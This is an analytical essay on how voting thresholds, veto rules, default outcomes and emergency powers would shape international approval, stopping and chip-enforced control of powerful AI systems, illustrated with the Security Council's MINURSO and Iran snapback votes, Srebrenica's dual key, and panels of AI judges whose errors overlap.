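A government may also withhold its vote to get something in return. Buchanan and Tullock (1962) explain in *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* why the threshold affects how much it can demand. They ask which voting rule a rational person would choose before knowing what the votes would be about. The best rule minimizes the total of two costs. External costs are the harm from decisions that others make against the person's wishes, and they fall to zero under unanimity. Decision-making costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, and they rise steeply near unanimity. In another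 chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they point out that if only decision-making costs mattered, the best rule would be to let one person decide.

The steep rise comes from bargaining. Under a low threshold, a voter who asks for too much gets nothing, because the others turn to someone else. Under unanimity, the others need every voter's consent, so a voter can gain by holding out. If all five governments in an AI scheme had to agree, one could ask for access to chips or a trade concession in exchange for approving a deployment that it already considered safe. Under a four-of-five rule, the other four could go ahead without it, though any two governments could still hold out together.

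Bargaining can also push governments to vote yes. If one of the five always votes yes because another has paid it, the chance that a dangerous system passes rises from 0.7% to 2.7% under four of five, and from 5.8% to 18% under three of five. Unanimity resists this best, keeping the chance below 0.2%, but it also makes each government's vote worth the most, because any one of them can block approval.

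Buchanan and Tullock conclude that no single rule suits every decision. A person whose property could be badly damaged by a decision may insist on something close to unanimity, while ordinary public services need a lower threshold. Their argument fits permissions better than stop orders, because unanimity protects each government only from what the group decides to do, not from a dangerous system the group fails to stop.

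Tsebelis uses the European Community as an example of what a lower threshold can achieve. Until 1987, its governments mostly decided by unanimity, although their treaty allowed qualified majorities (weighted supermajorities). The Single European Act then brought qualified majority voting into use, and within five years the Community had considered hundreds of laws and completed its single market. The voting rule was probably not the only cause, since the same act committed governments to completing the market, but the rule did remove each government's power to hold up such a law alone.

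Adding a veto player sometimes changes nothing. In Tsebelis's model, a player whose position lies between those of two existing veto players is "absorbed", because it will accept any change that both of them prefer to the status quo. If Australia and Britain both had vetoes and New Zealand's views always fell between theirs, giving New Zealand a veto would not block any more proposals. The difficulty of getting a decision therefore depends less on the number of required signatures than on how far apart the approvers' views are.

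The number of approvals required may even change how honest approvers vote. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) models jurors who vote strategically. When a conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote to convict matters only if everyone else also votes to convict. A juror who reasons this way may take the others' votes as evidence of guilt and convict despite private doubts. Unanimous juries can then often convict the innocent and acquit the guilty, and the risk of convicting an innocent person can grow with the size of the jury. Similarly, an inspector with doubts about a model might approve it because they assume four other governments have checked it properly.

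### Governments that make the same mistake

The figures in the table also hold only if the governments make their mistakes independently, but they may all rely on the same safety test. Suppose the test misses one dangerous system in ten, all five governments approve that system, and they judge the other nine as before. The share of dangerous systems that pass would then rise from 0.03% to 10% under unanimity, and from 5.8% to 15% under three of five. Unanimity would still let fewer dangerous systems through, but its proportional advantage would be much smaller.

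Nobody seems to have measured how much governments' errors about AI safety overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap in panels of AI models, which approvers may well use to review code or check a developer's claims. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers a set of language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The models often failed on the same items. A standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)φ), converts the number of models, n, and the average correlation between their errors, φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes. Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time,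 compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same accuracy. Kohli's estimates for human annotators were higher, between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes depending on the task.

Mixing models from different developers may not prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that neither model family nor prompt style could simply explain the errors they shared. Approvers who want independent judgments probably need different tests and evidence as well as different models.

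The choice of threshold still matters. In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks that included reviewing code and checking facts. They chose a voting threshold for each committee and tested it on new items. Thresholds that reflected the relative harm of wrongly approving and wrongly rejecting reduced the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors increased the reduction to 16%. A designer who cannot measure shared errors can therefore still get most of the benefit by considering only the harm from each kind of mistake. But if errors are almost perfectly correlated, every threshold gives almost the same result as a single approver.

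One powerful party might also control all the approvers. In *When Consensus Acquits*, Dewan considers the Sanhedrin, the court that tried capital cases under Talmudic law, which acquitted a defendant if its judges all voted to convict. Dewan argues that this rule made sense if a ruler might have captured the court. Captured judges would all convict regardless of guilt, so a single dissent showed that the judges were free. In the example of the five governments, if there is more than about a 1.1% chance that someone has secured all five yes votes in advance, five yes votes are weaker evidence of safety than four yes votes and one no.

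An AI body should not reject a system just because every government approves it. A state that could direct five governments could tell one of them to dissent, although Dewan argues that this would be harder than forcing a unanimous verdict. An AI body could more easily copy the Sanhedrin's voting order, in which the most junior judges voted first so that they could not defer to their seniors. Its least powerful members could vote first, or all members could submit sealed votes.

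### Who can block a decision in Forethought's plan

Major decisions in Forethought's plan need two-thirds of the votes and the support of two-thirds of the founders. The United States can block these decisions alone, because all the other countries together have only 48% of the votes. No other country has a veto, but any four of the nine founders can block a decision together, because six must agree.

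The United States also needs almost 15 percentage points more to reach two-thirds of the votes, which is nearly all the votes held by the other eight founders. Without votes from countries outside the founding group, it would therefore need the support of practically all eight, not just the five needed to meet the requirement on the number of founders.

The founders' test would greatly reduce approvals of dangerous systems if the founders judged independently. Suppose each was as accurate as the five governments in the example, and the weighted vote never blocked an approval. Requiring approval from the United States and at least five of the other eight founders would then let through 90% of safe systems and 0.2% of dangerous ones. The United States alone would also approve 90% of safe systems, but it would approve 20% of dangerous ones. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because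 five of the nine founders already share intelligence and might rely on the same assessments.

However, the American share of the votes may not stay at 52%. Companies can buy shares but get no votes, and the draft treaty does not specify what happens to the votes those shares would have carried. If companies buy all of the 23% on sale, and the remaining votes are rescaled to 100%, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, so only the founders' test would still bind the United States, and the draft treaty leaves that test out. Read literally, the draft would then let the American government alone decide when to deploy a model, and even amend the treaty.

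The United States reaches two-thirds of the votes once 22% of all equity carries no votes, but companies might not need to buy that much. The draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit only for members, so the 10% reserved for countries in good standing may not carry votes either. In that case, companies would need to buy just 12%. The plan also sells the companies' 23% in stages. If unsold shares don't count towards the total, the United States would have more than two-thirds of the votes before any company invested.

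If the project does not rescale the votes, major decisions instead become harder to pass, because shares held by companies work like permanent absences. With companies holding 23%, the United States would have to find its extra 15 points among the 25 that other countries held.

The original Intelsat avoided this ambiguity. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes and could never fall below 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5% from other members. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% if members hadn't agreed within 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the European members could delay such a decision but not block it permanently. Most decisions were unanimous, although that record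 would not show pocket vetoes.

Intelsat counted the extra votes separately, so the United States could not meet the requirement alone, however large its share became. An AGI treaty could use the same wording, or it could state the founders' test and specify whether shares without votes count towards the total.

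## What happens by default when the parties cannot agree

Intelsat handled some deadlocks by requiring fewer votes after 60 days. Most agreements have no such rule, so if a proposal fails and nobody can find a substitute, the default determines what happens next. The default also affects how hard each party bargains beforehand, because everyone knows what will happen if they fail to agree.

Suppose five governments have licensed a company to run a powerful AI model for one year, on condition that it serves only approved customers and passes a monthly safety test. The license is about to run out, and all five must agree on new terms. The table shows four possible defaults.

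| Default | What happens to the model | Who can afford to wait |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo continues | It keeps running, and the old conditions no longer bind the company | Governments that want no conditions |
| The activity stops | The company shuts it down | Governments that want it off or do not depend on it |
| The last rule stays in force | It keeps running under the old conditions | Governments content with the old conditions |
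| A restrictive baseline applies | It keeps running only for a few uses fixed in advance, such as hospital work | Governments that need only those uses |

A government that can accept the default has the stronger bargaining position, because it can turn down any offer it likes less. Suppose the company's home government wants to keep monthly tests and the other four want weekly ones. If the old conditions stay in force after a deadlock, the home government can veto weekly tests and lose nothing. If the model shuts down instead, the home government loses the most and will probably accept weekly tests, even though the voting rule is the same.

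The Security Council's default depends on what it is voting on. When it rejects a draft resolution proposing something new, such as a demand for a ceasefire, the status quo continues. But many peacekeeping mandates have an end date, and if the Council cannot agree to renew one, the mission closes.

### How the UN mission in Western Sahara ended

Morocco annexed Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony, in 1975. It then fought the Polisario Front, an independence movement backed by Algeria, until the UN brokered a ceasefire in 1991. The Council created MINURSO, a mission to monitor the truce and organize a referendum on the territory's future. The referendum never took place because the two sides could not agree on who should vote. The Polisario left the ceasefire in 2020, but the Council kept renewing the mission.

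The mission's renewal in October 2025 was already contentious. The resolution made Morocco's plan for autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the basis for negotiations. Eleven members voted for it, China, Pakistan and Russia abstained, and Algeria did not take part (United Nations, 2025). According to *Russia reveals*, published by the advocacy site No te olvides del Sahara Occidental, Russia said after the vote that it would have vetoed the text if it had still described the Moroccan plan as the only solution. If that account is right, the approaching deadline helped to produce a compromise in which the United States gave up some wording, Russia tolerated the rest, and the mission got another year.

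In 2026 the United States proposed stronger wording, which made the Moroccan plan the "only basis" for further talks. Accounts differ on what its draft would have done to the mission. Lederer reported that it would have closed MINURSO on April 30, 2027 and created a political mission in its place. Gaston's *Beyond the Veto* and Western Sahara Resource Watch's *US and Russia veto competing Western Sahara resolutions, leaving MINURSO's future uncertain* both describe a one-year extension under a different name. By either account, the mission would have lasted at least six more months. On October 30, the day before the mandate expired, eleven members voted for the draft, three abstained, and Russia vetoed it.

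Russia's own draft would have renewed the existing mandate for a year without changes. It won only three votes, so the American vote against it was not a veto, although Western Sahara Resource Watch, a campaign group, counts it as one. Eleven members abstained, including at least eight that had just voted for the American text. They may have abstained out of loyalty to that text or because they expected the United States to veto the Russian one anyway. If six of them had voted in favor, the United States would have had to choose publicly between vetoing the draft and accepting a plain renewal.

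The Council had almost no time left to find a third text. Britain's ambassador urged the members that had not supported the American draft to find a solution based on it, according to Newsroom America's *UK Urges UN Members to Salvage Western Sahara Mission* (2026). The Council could also have adopted a shorter extension, but it did not. The mission stopped operating on November 1. The UN began sending home about 160 military observers, reducing the mission's civilian and affiliated staff of 180, and closing about 13 sites, the Associated Press reported in *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase* (2026).

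Morocco gained most from the deadlock, although it had no vote. It already administers nearly all of the territory, and its royal palace dismissed the mission as an "instrument to internationalize the dispute", according to ABC News' *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026). In allAfrica's *Morocco Lauds End of 35-Year Minurso Mission in Sahara* (2026), the palace called the outcome a significant step toward closing the issue at the UN. The Polisario, which had thanked Russia for its veto, later called the end of the mission "an unacceptable decision". Russia kept the American wording out of a resolution, but the mission it had tried to renew ended.

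Neither draft would have closed the mission that weekend. Gaston warns that the UN may lose its ability to monitor the area, report on it and calm incidents, while tensions continue along the ceasefire line. The General Assembly debated the veto in November, but the debate did not restore the mandate.

A different default would have reversed the bargaining positions. If the old mandate had stayed in force until the Council agreed on a new one, Russia could have secured what its draft proposed by using its veto, and the United States would have had to offer something in return for changes. The UN mission in Kosovo has such a default under Resolution 1244 of 1999. It continues unless the Council decides otherwise, so a single permanent member can keep it in place with its veto.

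Automatic extension also has a drawback. MINURSO had spent 35 years preparing for a referendum that never happened, and under the Kosovo rule any one permanent member could have kept the mission going indefinitely. An automatic extension of perhaps three months would be a compromise. Governments would probably treat the end of the extension as the real deadline, but the UN would at least have time to close the mission in an orderly way or hand over its work.

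The case is a warning against putting an end date on safeguards in an AI agreement. Letting permission to run a dangerous model expire favors caution, because the model stops unless the approvers agree to continue. But if the inspectors' mandate expires, a government that dislikes inspections only has to wait. The thirty-day limit on urgent rule changes in the MIRI researchers' draft carries a similar risk.

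### Reversing the veto on Iran sanctions

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and in return Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted earlier UN sanctions. Western governments worried that if Iran broke the deal, Russia or China would veto any attempt to restore the sanctions. The resolution therefore included a procedure, known as "snapback", to prevent a veto from blocking their return.

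Any state in the Iran nuclear deal could notify the UN Security Council that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments. The Council then had 30 days to adopt a resolution that kept the sanctions lifted. If it did not, the old sanctions returned automatically. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to prevent this, because keeping the sanctions lifted required a resolution to pass. Britain, France or the United States could bring the sanctions back by vetoing that resolution.

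Britain, France and Germany started the procedure on August 28, 2025. On September 19, the Council rejected a draft to keep the sanctions lifted, with four votes in favor, nine against and two abstentions. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay their return by six months also won only four votes. The sanctions returned on September 27. They freeze Iranian assets abroad, halt arms deals and penalize the development of ballistic missiles, among other measures.

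The snapback procedure worked as its designers intended, but the draft to keep the sanctions lifted was five votes short and would have failed even if no member had a veto. Nobody knows how well snapback would work in the hardest case, where one permanent member uses it to restore sanctions that the other fourteen members want to keep lifted.

Russia and China refused to accept the result, and they were soon able to veto a measure to help enforce it. Snapback had also restored the Council's sanctions committee and authorized a panel of experts to monitor compliance. The UN Secretary-General proposed members for the panel, but they never won approval, according to the Associated Press in *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026). In September 2026, the United States proposed extending the panel's mandate for another year. Eleven members voted in favor, Pakistan and Somalia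 abstained, and Russia and China vetoed the draft.

Russia's ambassador argued that the extension had no legal basis because snapback had been illegal. China's representative blamed the United States for the dispute, citing its withdrawal from the nuclear deal and its two rounds of strikes on Iran during negotiations, according to *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (Global Issues, 2026). The American representative said the vetoes were meant to keep the experts from exposing prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners, and were part of a wider effort to stop experts from monitoring sanctions. In 2024, a Russian veto had ended UN monitoring of the sanctions on North Korea.

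The sanctions on Iran are still in effect, but the UN has no panel to report who breaks them. The drafters reversed the default only for the sanctions. The panel had an ordinary mandate that had to be renewed, so a veto was enough to end it, and its members needed an approval that opponents could withhold. When the default is reversed for a restriction, the inspectors' mandate, appointment and budget need the same protection. Otherwise, a government that cannot block the restriction can still undermine it by blocking one of these.

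An AI treaty could use snapback to prevent a government from keeping its own system running by vetoing stop orders. Permission to run the system would end 30 days after any approver reported a serious danger, unless the approvers voted to let it continue.

The effect of snapback would depend heavily on how many votes were needed to continue. If all five governments in the earlier example had to agree, one hostile government could shut down any system. If three votes were enough, the error rates would match those of a stop order that needs three votes, except when governments abstain or stay away, because under snapback a missing vote helps to shut the system down.

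The 30-day period is a weakness when applied to AI, since a dangerous system could do a lot of harm while the governments debated. A treaty could suspend the system during that time, but then every false alarm would shut down a safe system for up to a month.

### Rules that expire on the chip

Snapback also depends on governments to carry out the sanctions it restores. A flexHEG, the device that would enforce signed rules on an AI chip, could apply a default without waiting for anyone to cooperate. Onni Aarne and James Petrie discuss the options in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*.

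In the basic scheme, the approvers are major states or groups of states. During assembly, the manufacturer builds each approver's public key, a number used to check digital signatures, into a security processor. The chip accepts new rules only if every approver has signed them. Each set of rules expires after a limited time, such as three months, tracked by a clock on the device. If the chip's owner has not installed newer rules by then, the chip locks. If the approvers cannot agree on new rules, a smaller group of them, such as a majority, can prevent this by signing an extension of the old ones.

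The rules expire because a chip owner might otherwise ignore new ones. Aarne and Petrie consider a milder method, in which owners would prove which rules their chips were running and face retaliation if those rules were out of date. But if chips could revert to earlier versions, an owner could install the new rules, prove it, and then go back to the old ones. If chips could not revert, a state could wait to update until its rivals had, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rules prohibited.

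It is uncertain how long each rule should last before it expires. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions, so that engineers can fix bugs quickly, and longer periods once the software is stable. If AI developed very fast, the periods might have to become shorter again. But each expiry date is another chance for a deadlock. If each renewal had a 5% chance of failing (an invented figure) and the failures were independent, three-month rules would expire without a replacement at least once in 19% of years, compared with 46% for one-month rules.

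### Hostage-taking and secret extensions

Without an extension procedure, any approver could lock every chip in the system by refusing to sign, and could demand concessions in exchange for its signature, as under any unanimity rule. The danger would be greatest if an approver had secretly found a way around the locks on its own chips, because its refusal would then disable its rivals' chips but not its own.

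Letting a single approver extend the old rules would remove this threat but create another. If all five approvers signed stricter rules in response to new evidence of danger, one of them could secretly sign an extension of the old rules and keep using them in some of its data centers. The chips there could not detect that stricter rules existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension makes secret extensions harder and hostage-taking easier. With five approvers, the numbers are as follows.

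| Signatures needed for an extension | Approvers needed to extend the old rules secretly | Approvers needed to lock every chip by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

The last two columns add up to six in every row, one more than the number of approvers, so no threshold protects strongly against both abuses. Small groups are especially vulnerable. With three approvers and a majority rule, any two can secretly extend the old rules or threaten a lockdown to extract something from the third.

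Aarne and Petrie suggest technical measures against secret extensions. Chips could be built to prove remotely which rules they were running and to prevent a return to earlier ones. But a government could move some of its chips to a secret data center and claim they had been lost in transit. Alternatively, each approver could keep its signing key inside a flexHEG device that numbered every signature in sequence, so that the approver could not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. If numbering worked, a designer could set a low threshold for extensions and worry much less about hostage-taking.

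### Old rules and the most risk-tolerant approver

Even with a low threshold for extensions, outdated rules could stay in force. A new restriction needs every approver's signature, but extending the old rules needs only a few, so an approver that dislikes the restriction can block it while the old rules continue. Aarne and Petrie warn that the most risk-tolerant approver would dominate decisions about how much risk the system accepts. Adding approvers would generally make this worse, because a larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant one.

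If each approver independently signs a necessary restriction with probability 0.9, going from five approvers to ten cuts the chance that all of them sign from 59% to 35%. If even one refuses, the chips keep running under rules that are too weak, as long as enough approvers extend them.

If extensions need a majority, the cautious approvers have some leverage. Three of the five could refuse to extend the old rules until the other two accepted stricter ones. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this, since such a group could insist on more safety or on sharing the benefits of AI more fairly. But carrying out the threat would also hurt the cautious governments, because a lockdown would disable their own chips. Others might not believe the threat if it came from a government that depended heavily on AI in its hospitals or power grid.

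Without extensions, power shifts to the most cautious approver. The chips lock unless everyone signs, so that one party can stop all the chips by refusing. A unanimity rule can therefore favor either recklessness or caution, depending on what happens by default when the parties don't agree.

Aarne and Petrie present a case for accepting this veto instead of trying to remove it. Frontier AI development could affect all of humanity and might even threaten its existence, so it may be reasonable to require every major party's consent for the work to continue. The argument is strongest for research chips, where a deadlock would delay new systems. It is much weaker for deployment chips, which run systems already in use, because locking them could cut off services people rely on. The scheme would therefore need a reliable way to keep deployment chips from doing research.

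Even for research, the argument assumes that approvers would use the veto mostly out of concern about danger. But under the scheme, a country that is behind in AI could block research until the leaders share their technology. Whether that is extortion or fair compensation for accepting a global risk depends partly on how dangerous the research is. The case for the veto is therefore convincing if frontier research might cause a catastrophe, but much weaker if the likely harms are modest.

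### What a baseline would fix

Letting a supermajority sign new rules would avoid both vetoes, but Aarne and Petrie expect major states to reject this because the others could combine against them. For example, a supermajority might slow down a type of chip used mainly by one country, over a political disagreement or to force that country to share its technology. Major states would therefore probably insist on vetoes. Smaller states might share one by acting as a single approver.

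A restrictive baseline would make these choices less dangerous. When its current rules expired, a chip would fall back to a permanent set of limited permissions instead of locking. It might run any computation as part of a small enough cluster with a slow enough network connection. It might also keep running workloads that the approvers had previously declared safe, such as a tested model. Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights because it would protect some uses from whatever the approvers later decided.

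If the baseline allowed most uses other than research, a deadlock would halt frontier development but leave most everyday services running. An approver that refused to sign would then have less leverage. The scheme might not need extensions, which would also end the problem of secret ones. A government outvoted under a supermajority rule could refuse the new rules and fall back to the baseline. Major states would still object to losing frontier research indefinitely, so the baseline would reduce the pressure on them but not remove it.

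The baseline has two other weaknesses. Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early versions of the technology. Nobody could revoke the permission it gives, either, so if a model approved as safe later proved dangerous, chips could keep running it even if the approvers signed a stop order. A safer baseline would include only small computations and require approvers to renew their consent for powerful models, but more services would then stop in a deadlock.

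Aarne and Petrie also describe a "ratchet", in which rules can only become more permissive. After a serious AI accident, governments might ban all large computations on new chips and then allow particular kinds one at a time. Updates would be optional, since each would only give owners more freedom. No rules would expire, so no approver could threaten a lockdown. A deadlock would leave the existing ban in place.

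This suits governments that agree AI is dangerous but do not know how dangerous. The first rules would have to be very strict, because nobody could tighten them later or force owners to install a security fix. Better algorithms might also make computations below the original limit dangerous. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect that governments would often want to start with looser rules and add restrictions as evidence accumulated, which would again require expiry dates and signatures. Even then, if someone discovered a danger the day after the approvers had signed three-month rules, the chips could keep running under them for the rest of the three months unless every approver signed a replacement sooner.

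## Who may act in an emergency

An agreement can include an emergency power, which lets someone act before the usual approvers agree if waiting for them would be too dangerous. By contrast, from 1993 to 1995, during the war in Bosnia, NATO planes could attack Bosnian Serb forces only if both the UN and NATO consented, even when those forces were already advancing on a town. This arrangement became known as the "dual key".

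An air attack on an advancing army is in effect a stop order. The dual key failed most clearly at Srebrenica, a mainly Muslim town in eastern Bosnia. In 1993 the Security Council had declared it a "safe area", one of six that UN peacekeepers were mandated to protect from attack. Bosnian Serb troops attacked on July 6, 1995 and captured the town five days later. They then murdered about 8,000 Bosnian Muslim men and boys, which international courts have ruled a genocide. The United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999) reconstructs who asked for planes and who refused the requests. Kofi Annan, who submitted the report as Secretary-General, had run UN peacekeeping for much of the war and accepted that the UN shared responsibility.

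### How a request reached NATO

The UN distinguished two kinds of air attack. Close air support was a limited strike to defend peacekeepers under fire, and Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's Special Representative in Zagreb, could approve it for the UN. Air strikes were broader attacks, and only the Secretary-General could approve them for the UN. NATO also had to approve both kinds.

To reach NATO, a request for close air support from the commander of the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica had to pass through UN headquarters in Tuzla, Sarajevo, and then Zagreb. In Zagreb, the Force Commander, the UN's senior general in the region, advised Akashi. The "dual" key therefore had at least four points on the UN side where a request could fail. If each had let through 90% of the justified requests it received (an invented figure), only 66% would have reached NATO.

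| Date | Request from the Dutch battalion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 6, early afternoon | Close air support after tank fire hit an observation post | Tuzla approved; Sarajevo discouraged the request |
| July 8, early afternoon | Close air support as the same post came under fire again | Sarajevo discouraged the request and preferred to withdraw the crew |
| July 10, morning | Possible request, with no written record | No approval |
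| July 10, evening | Close air support as Serb infantry approached the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved; Zagreb waited until morning |
| July 11, from 7:45 a.m. | Close air support after expected air strikes did not come | Akashi approved at 12:17 p.m.; planes dropped bombs at about 2:40 p.m. |

The chief of staff in Sarajevo, who discouraged the first two requests, later explained that the Force Commander's rules allowed air power only as a last resort and that he did not think the situation had reached that point. According to the United Nations report, his superiors in Zagreb apparently agreed. But neither request went to Akashi, who had the power to decide, so the two refusals worked much like pocket vetoes. On July 9 an aide assured Akashi that Zagreb had received no request, which was technically true because Sarajevo had turned them down. Officials in New York did not know about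 the requests either. When a member of the Security Council asked for a chronology of requests the next day, the Secretary-General's representative gave no clear answer.

These early refusals may have done the most harm. Serb documents suggest that the attack at first had limited aims. Serb officials from the area later said they decided to take the whole town once they judged that the peacekeepers were unwilling or unable to stop them.

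By the evening of July 9, Serb forces were a kilometer from the town and held 30 Dutch soldiers. The UN warned them that it would call in NATO planes if they attacked a new line of Dutch positions. Serb forces advanced on the town the following evening, and the Dutch commander asked for planes. Aircraft that could fly at night were available within an hour. The Force Commander decided to wait because the pilots might hit the wrong people in the dark and confusion. Later that evening, the Dutch commander also reported that planes would not be useful until morning.

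At about 7 the next morning, the Dutch soldiers were in their bunkers, waiting for large air strikes that they believed would begin automatically, while their superiors were waiting for them to report a new attack and ask for close air support. The battalion appears to have sent a request at 7:45. An officer in Tuzla recalled from his log that he telephoned the battalion at 8:39 to confirm that Sarajevo had received it, but staff in Sarajevo did not remember any request at that time. The battalion then sent what may have been a second request, which reached Sarajevo at about 10. It may have been delayed for half an hour, perhaps because a staff officer in Tuzla found it incomplete or on the wrong form, or because the fax lines were down. Sarajevo then asked for more targets. Meanwhile the planes, in the air since 6 a.m., had to return to Italy to refuel.

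The paperwork may not have been necessary, because Zagreb had held a written request from Sarajevo since July 9, which the Force Commander and Akashi regarded as still valid. They were waiting only for updated targets and word that the Serbs had ignored the warning. Serb tanks resumed firing at about 11 a.m., and Akashi gave his approval 77 minutes later. Two NATO planes dropped two bombs almost seven hours after the morning's first request and half an hour after a Serb flag went up in the town.

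The Serbs then threatened to kill the captured Dutch soldiers and shell the refugees. The Dutch defense minister telephoned Akashi and asked him to stop the planes because Dutch troops were too close to the targets. Akashi felt he had no choice, and NATO halted the operation.

### The dual key or unwillingness to act

Former officials and officers who discussed the failure at a 2015 conference in The Hague agreed that the cumbersome dual key had hampered an effective response, according to a report from the US Holocaust Memorial Museum (2015). The delays on July 11 support that conclusion. Because the chain was so long, the people at the top also didn't know about the earlier refusals.

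However, in the UN's account, the refusals of these requests came from inside the UN, not from NATO, so the Dutch would have fared no better if the UN had been able to send the planes without NATO's consent. On the morning of July 11, the Secretary-General offered to delegate authority over air strikes to Akashi, which would have shortened the chain of approval, but Akashi declined.

UN officials had reasons to be reluctant. In May, Bosnian Serb forces had responded to air strikes near Sarajevo by taking hundreds of UN personnel hostage. On July 8, after the attack on Srebrenica had begun, the Force Commander told a meeting in Geneva that the UN troops in the safe areas amounted to 900 potential hostages. The peacekeepers on the ground were also cautious, and fired only over the heads of the advancing Serbs.

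It is harder to judge what would have happened if NATO had been able to act alone. It might have bombed sooner, since the United States, which had no ground troops in Bosnia, favored air power more than its allies did. But NATO's members also included Britain, France and the Netherlands, whose soldiers the Serbs could capture. Even under the existing system, the Dutch government had become an informal third approver. On July 10 the Force Commander asked for its position, and it replied that it would accept his decision even if the Serbs retaliated against the captured soldiers. The next day, a call from its defense minister ended the operation.

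The best evidence comes from events after the massacre. At a conference in London on July 21, Western governments agreed to respond with much heavier air power if Goražde, another safe area, was attacked. The Secretary-General then gave the UN's key for air strikes to the Force Commander. Akashi also transferred his authority over close air support to the Force Commander, who could delegate it to Rupert Smith, the UN commander in Sarajevo. At the end of August, a shell killed dozens of people at a Sarajevo market. Smith turned the UN's key while the Force Commander was away, and NATO began a bombing campaign that lasted into September.

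NATO still needed the UN's consent for that campaign, so the dual key alone cannot explain the inaction in July. The UN's key had passed from a diplomat to generals, in particular Smith. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that he had long argued for firmer action to break the cycle of Serb escalation and UN retreat. But governments had also changed their policy, and the last peacekeepers had left Goražde just before the bombing started, so the Serbs could no longer seize them. Nobody can confidently separate the effects of these changes.

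Unwillingness to act was therefore probably the main cause, and the dual key made it matter more. Because both organizations had to consent, the more reluctant one could block action, and in Bosnia that was the one whose people were most exposed to retaliation. In an AI agreement, the reluctant party might be a government whose banks and hospitals depend on the system the others want to halt. That government would need a backup for those services before anyone could rely on it to approve a stop order quickly.

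### Thirty days under the US–China agreement

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted lets the Director-General, who heads the technical body, tighten the limits on training at once. The tighter limits lapse after thirty days unless both governments on the Executive Council agree to keep them.

Such a power could be useful because training methods improve. The agreement bans training with more than 10²⁴ operations, but a model trained with that much computation in a few years would be more capable than one trained with it today. If researchers discovered how to build a dangerous model with a tenth of that amount, the Director-General could lower the limit to 10²³ the same day, without sending a request through a chain of offices. But if either government withheld its consent, the limit would go back up a month later, and developers could then use the new method.

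The Director-General might also hesitate to use the power. The council controls the appointment and the budget, so an official who halted one government's favored project could lose that government's support. At Srebrenica, a staff officer turned down requests without being ordered to, because he knew how restrictive his superior's rules were. It would help if the draft listed the test results that require a pause, because an official who ordered one would then be applying a rule that both governments had already accepted.

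Someone must also decide whether the emergency is over. The UN Charter's rule that parties to a dispute must abstain would not work in a council of two, because the government whose company is under suspicion would have to abstain, leaving its main rival to decide alone. An outside panel of scientists could settle the narrower question of whether the danger was real, although both governments would have to trust people they do not control.

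All these powers depend on cooperation from the country where the chips are. If it doesn't cooperate, Article XII of the draft allows "Protective Actions". The overview of the agreement lists disrupting the development of superintelligence "if needed" as a form of enforcement, along with export controls, sanctions and visa bans. Disruption is much more dangerous than a pause. If a government halts a training run by mistake, the run can resume, but if it sabotages or destroys a data center by mistake, no later review can undo the damage, and the owner may retaliate. Disruption therefore calls for stronger evidence than a pause does, and for a clear rule on who may decide. Without that rule, a government that has lost an argument in the council could treat the article as permission to act on its own.

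### Nine kill switches

Forethought's plan would spread the power to stop more widely, giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches in the project's data centers. The author mainly worries that the United States might take full control of the data centers once the project had built AGI. The switches could prevent this only if each founder could use them without American consent, though the author does not state this condition.

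Nine independent switches would cause more false stops than one. Suppose each founder independently has a 2% chance per year of using its switch wrongly, through a mistake, a technical fault or a political quarrel. The chance that none of the nine does so in a given year is 0.98⁹, or about 83%, so the project would have about a 17% chance of at least one false stop in any year, and about 60% over five years.

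If a stop needed two founders, the chance of a false stop would be at most about 1.3% a year, and lower if they had to act at the same time. But if only one founder noticed a real danger, it could not order a stop.

The 17% may be too high if founders share the same information. In the extreme case, one faulty warning would lead all nine to act together, and the chance would stay at 2%. But 2% may be too low for a founder that wants something from the others. Such a founder could also gain by threatening to use its switch, and a count of false stops would not include those threats.

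The running time lost to false stops depends mostly on how long each stop lasts. If each of nine founders has a 2% chance of causing a false stop in a given year, there would be an average of 0.18 false stops a year. If each lasted 48 hours, the project would lose about nine hours of running time a year. It would lose more than five days a year if each lasted thirty days, and about a month if each lasted six months. A designer can therefore give many parties a switch without losing much running time, provided false stops end quickly.

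The plan has no rule for ending a stop. The author does not say who would review one or who could restart the system, and the draft treaty leaves out the switches altogether. Restarting is not on the list of major decisions, so unless it counts as deploying a model, the United States could order a restart with its 52% of the votes. If a founder had cut the power because it feared an American takeover, its only recourse would then be to use its switch again.

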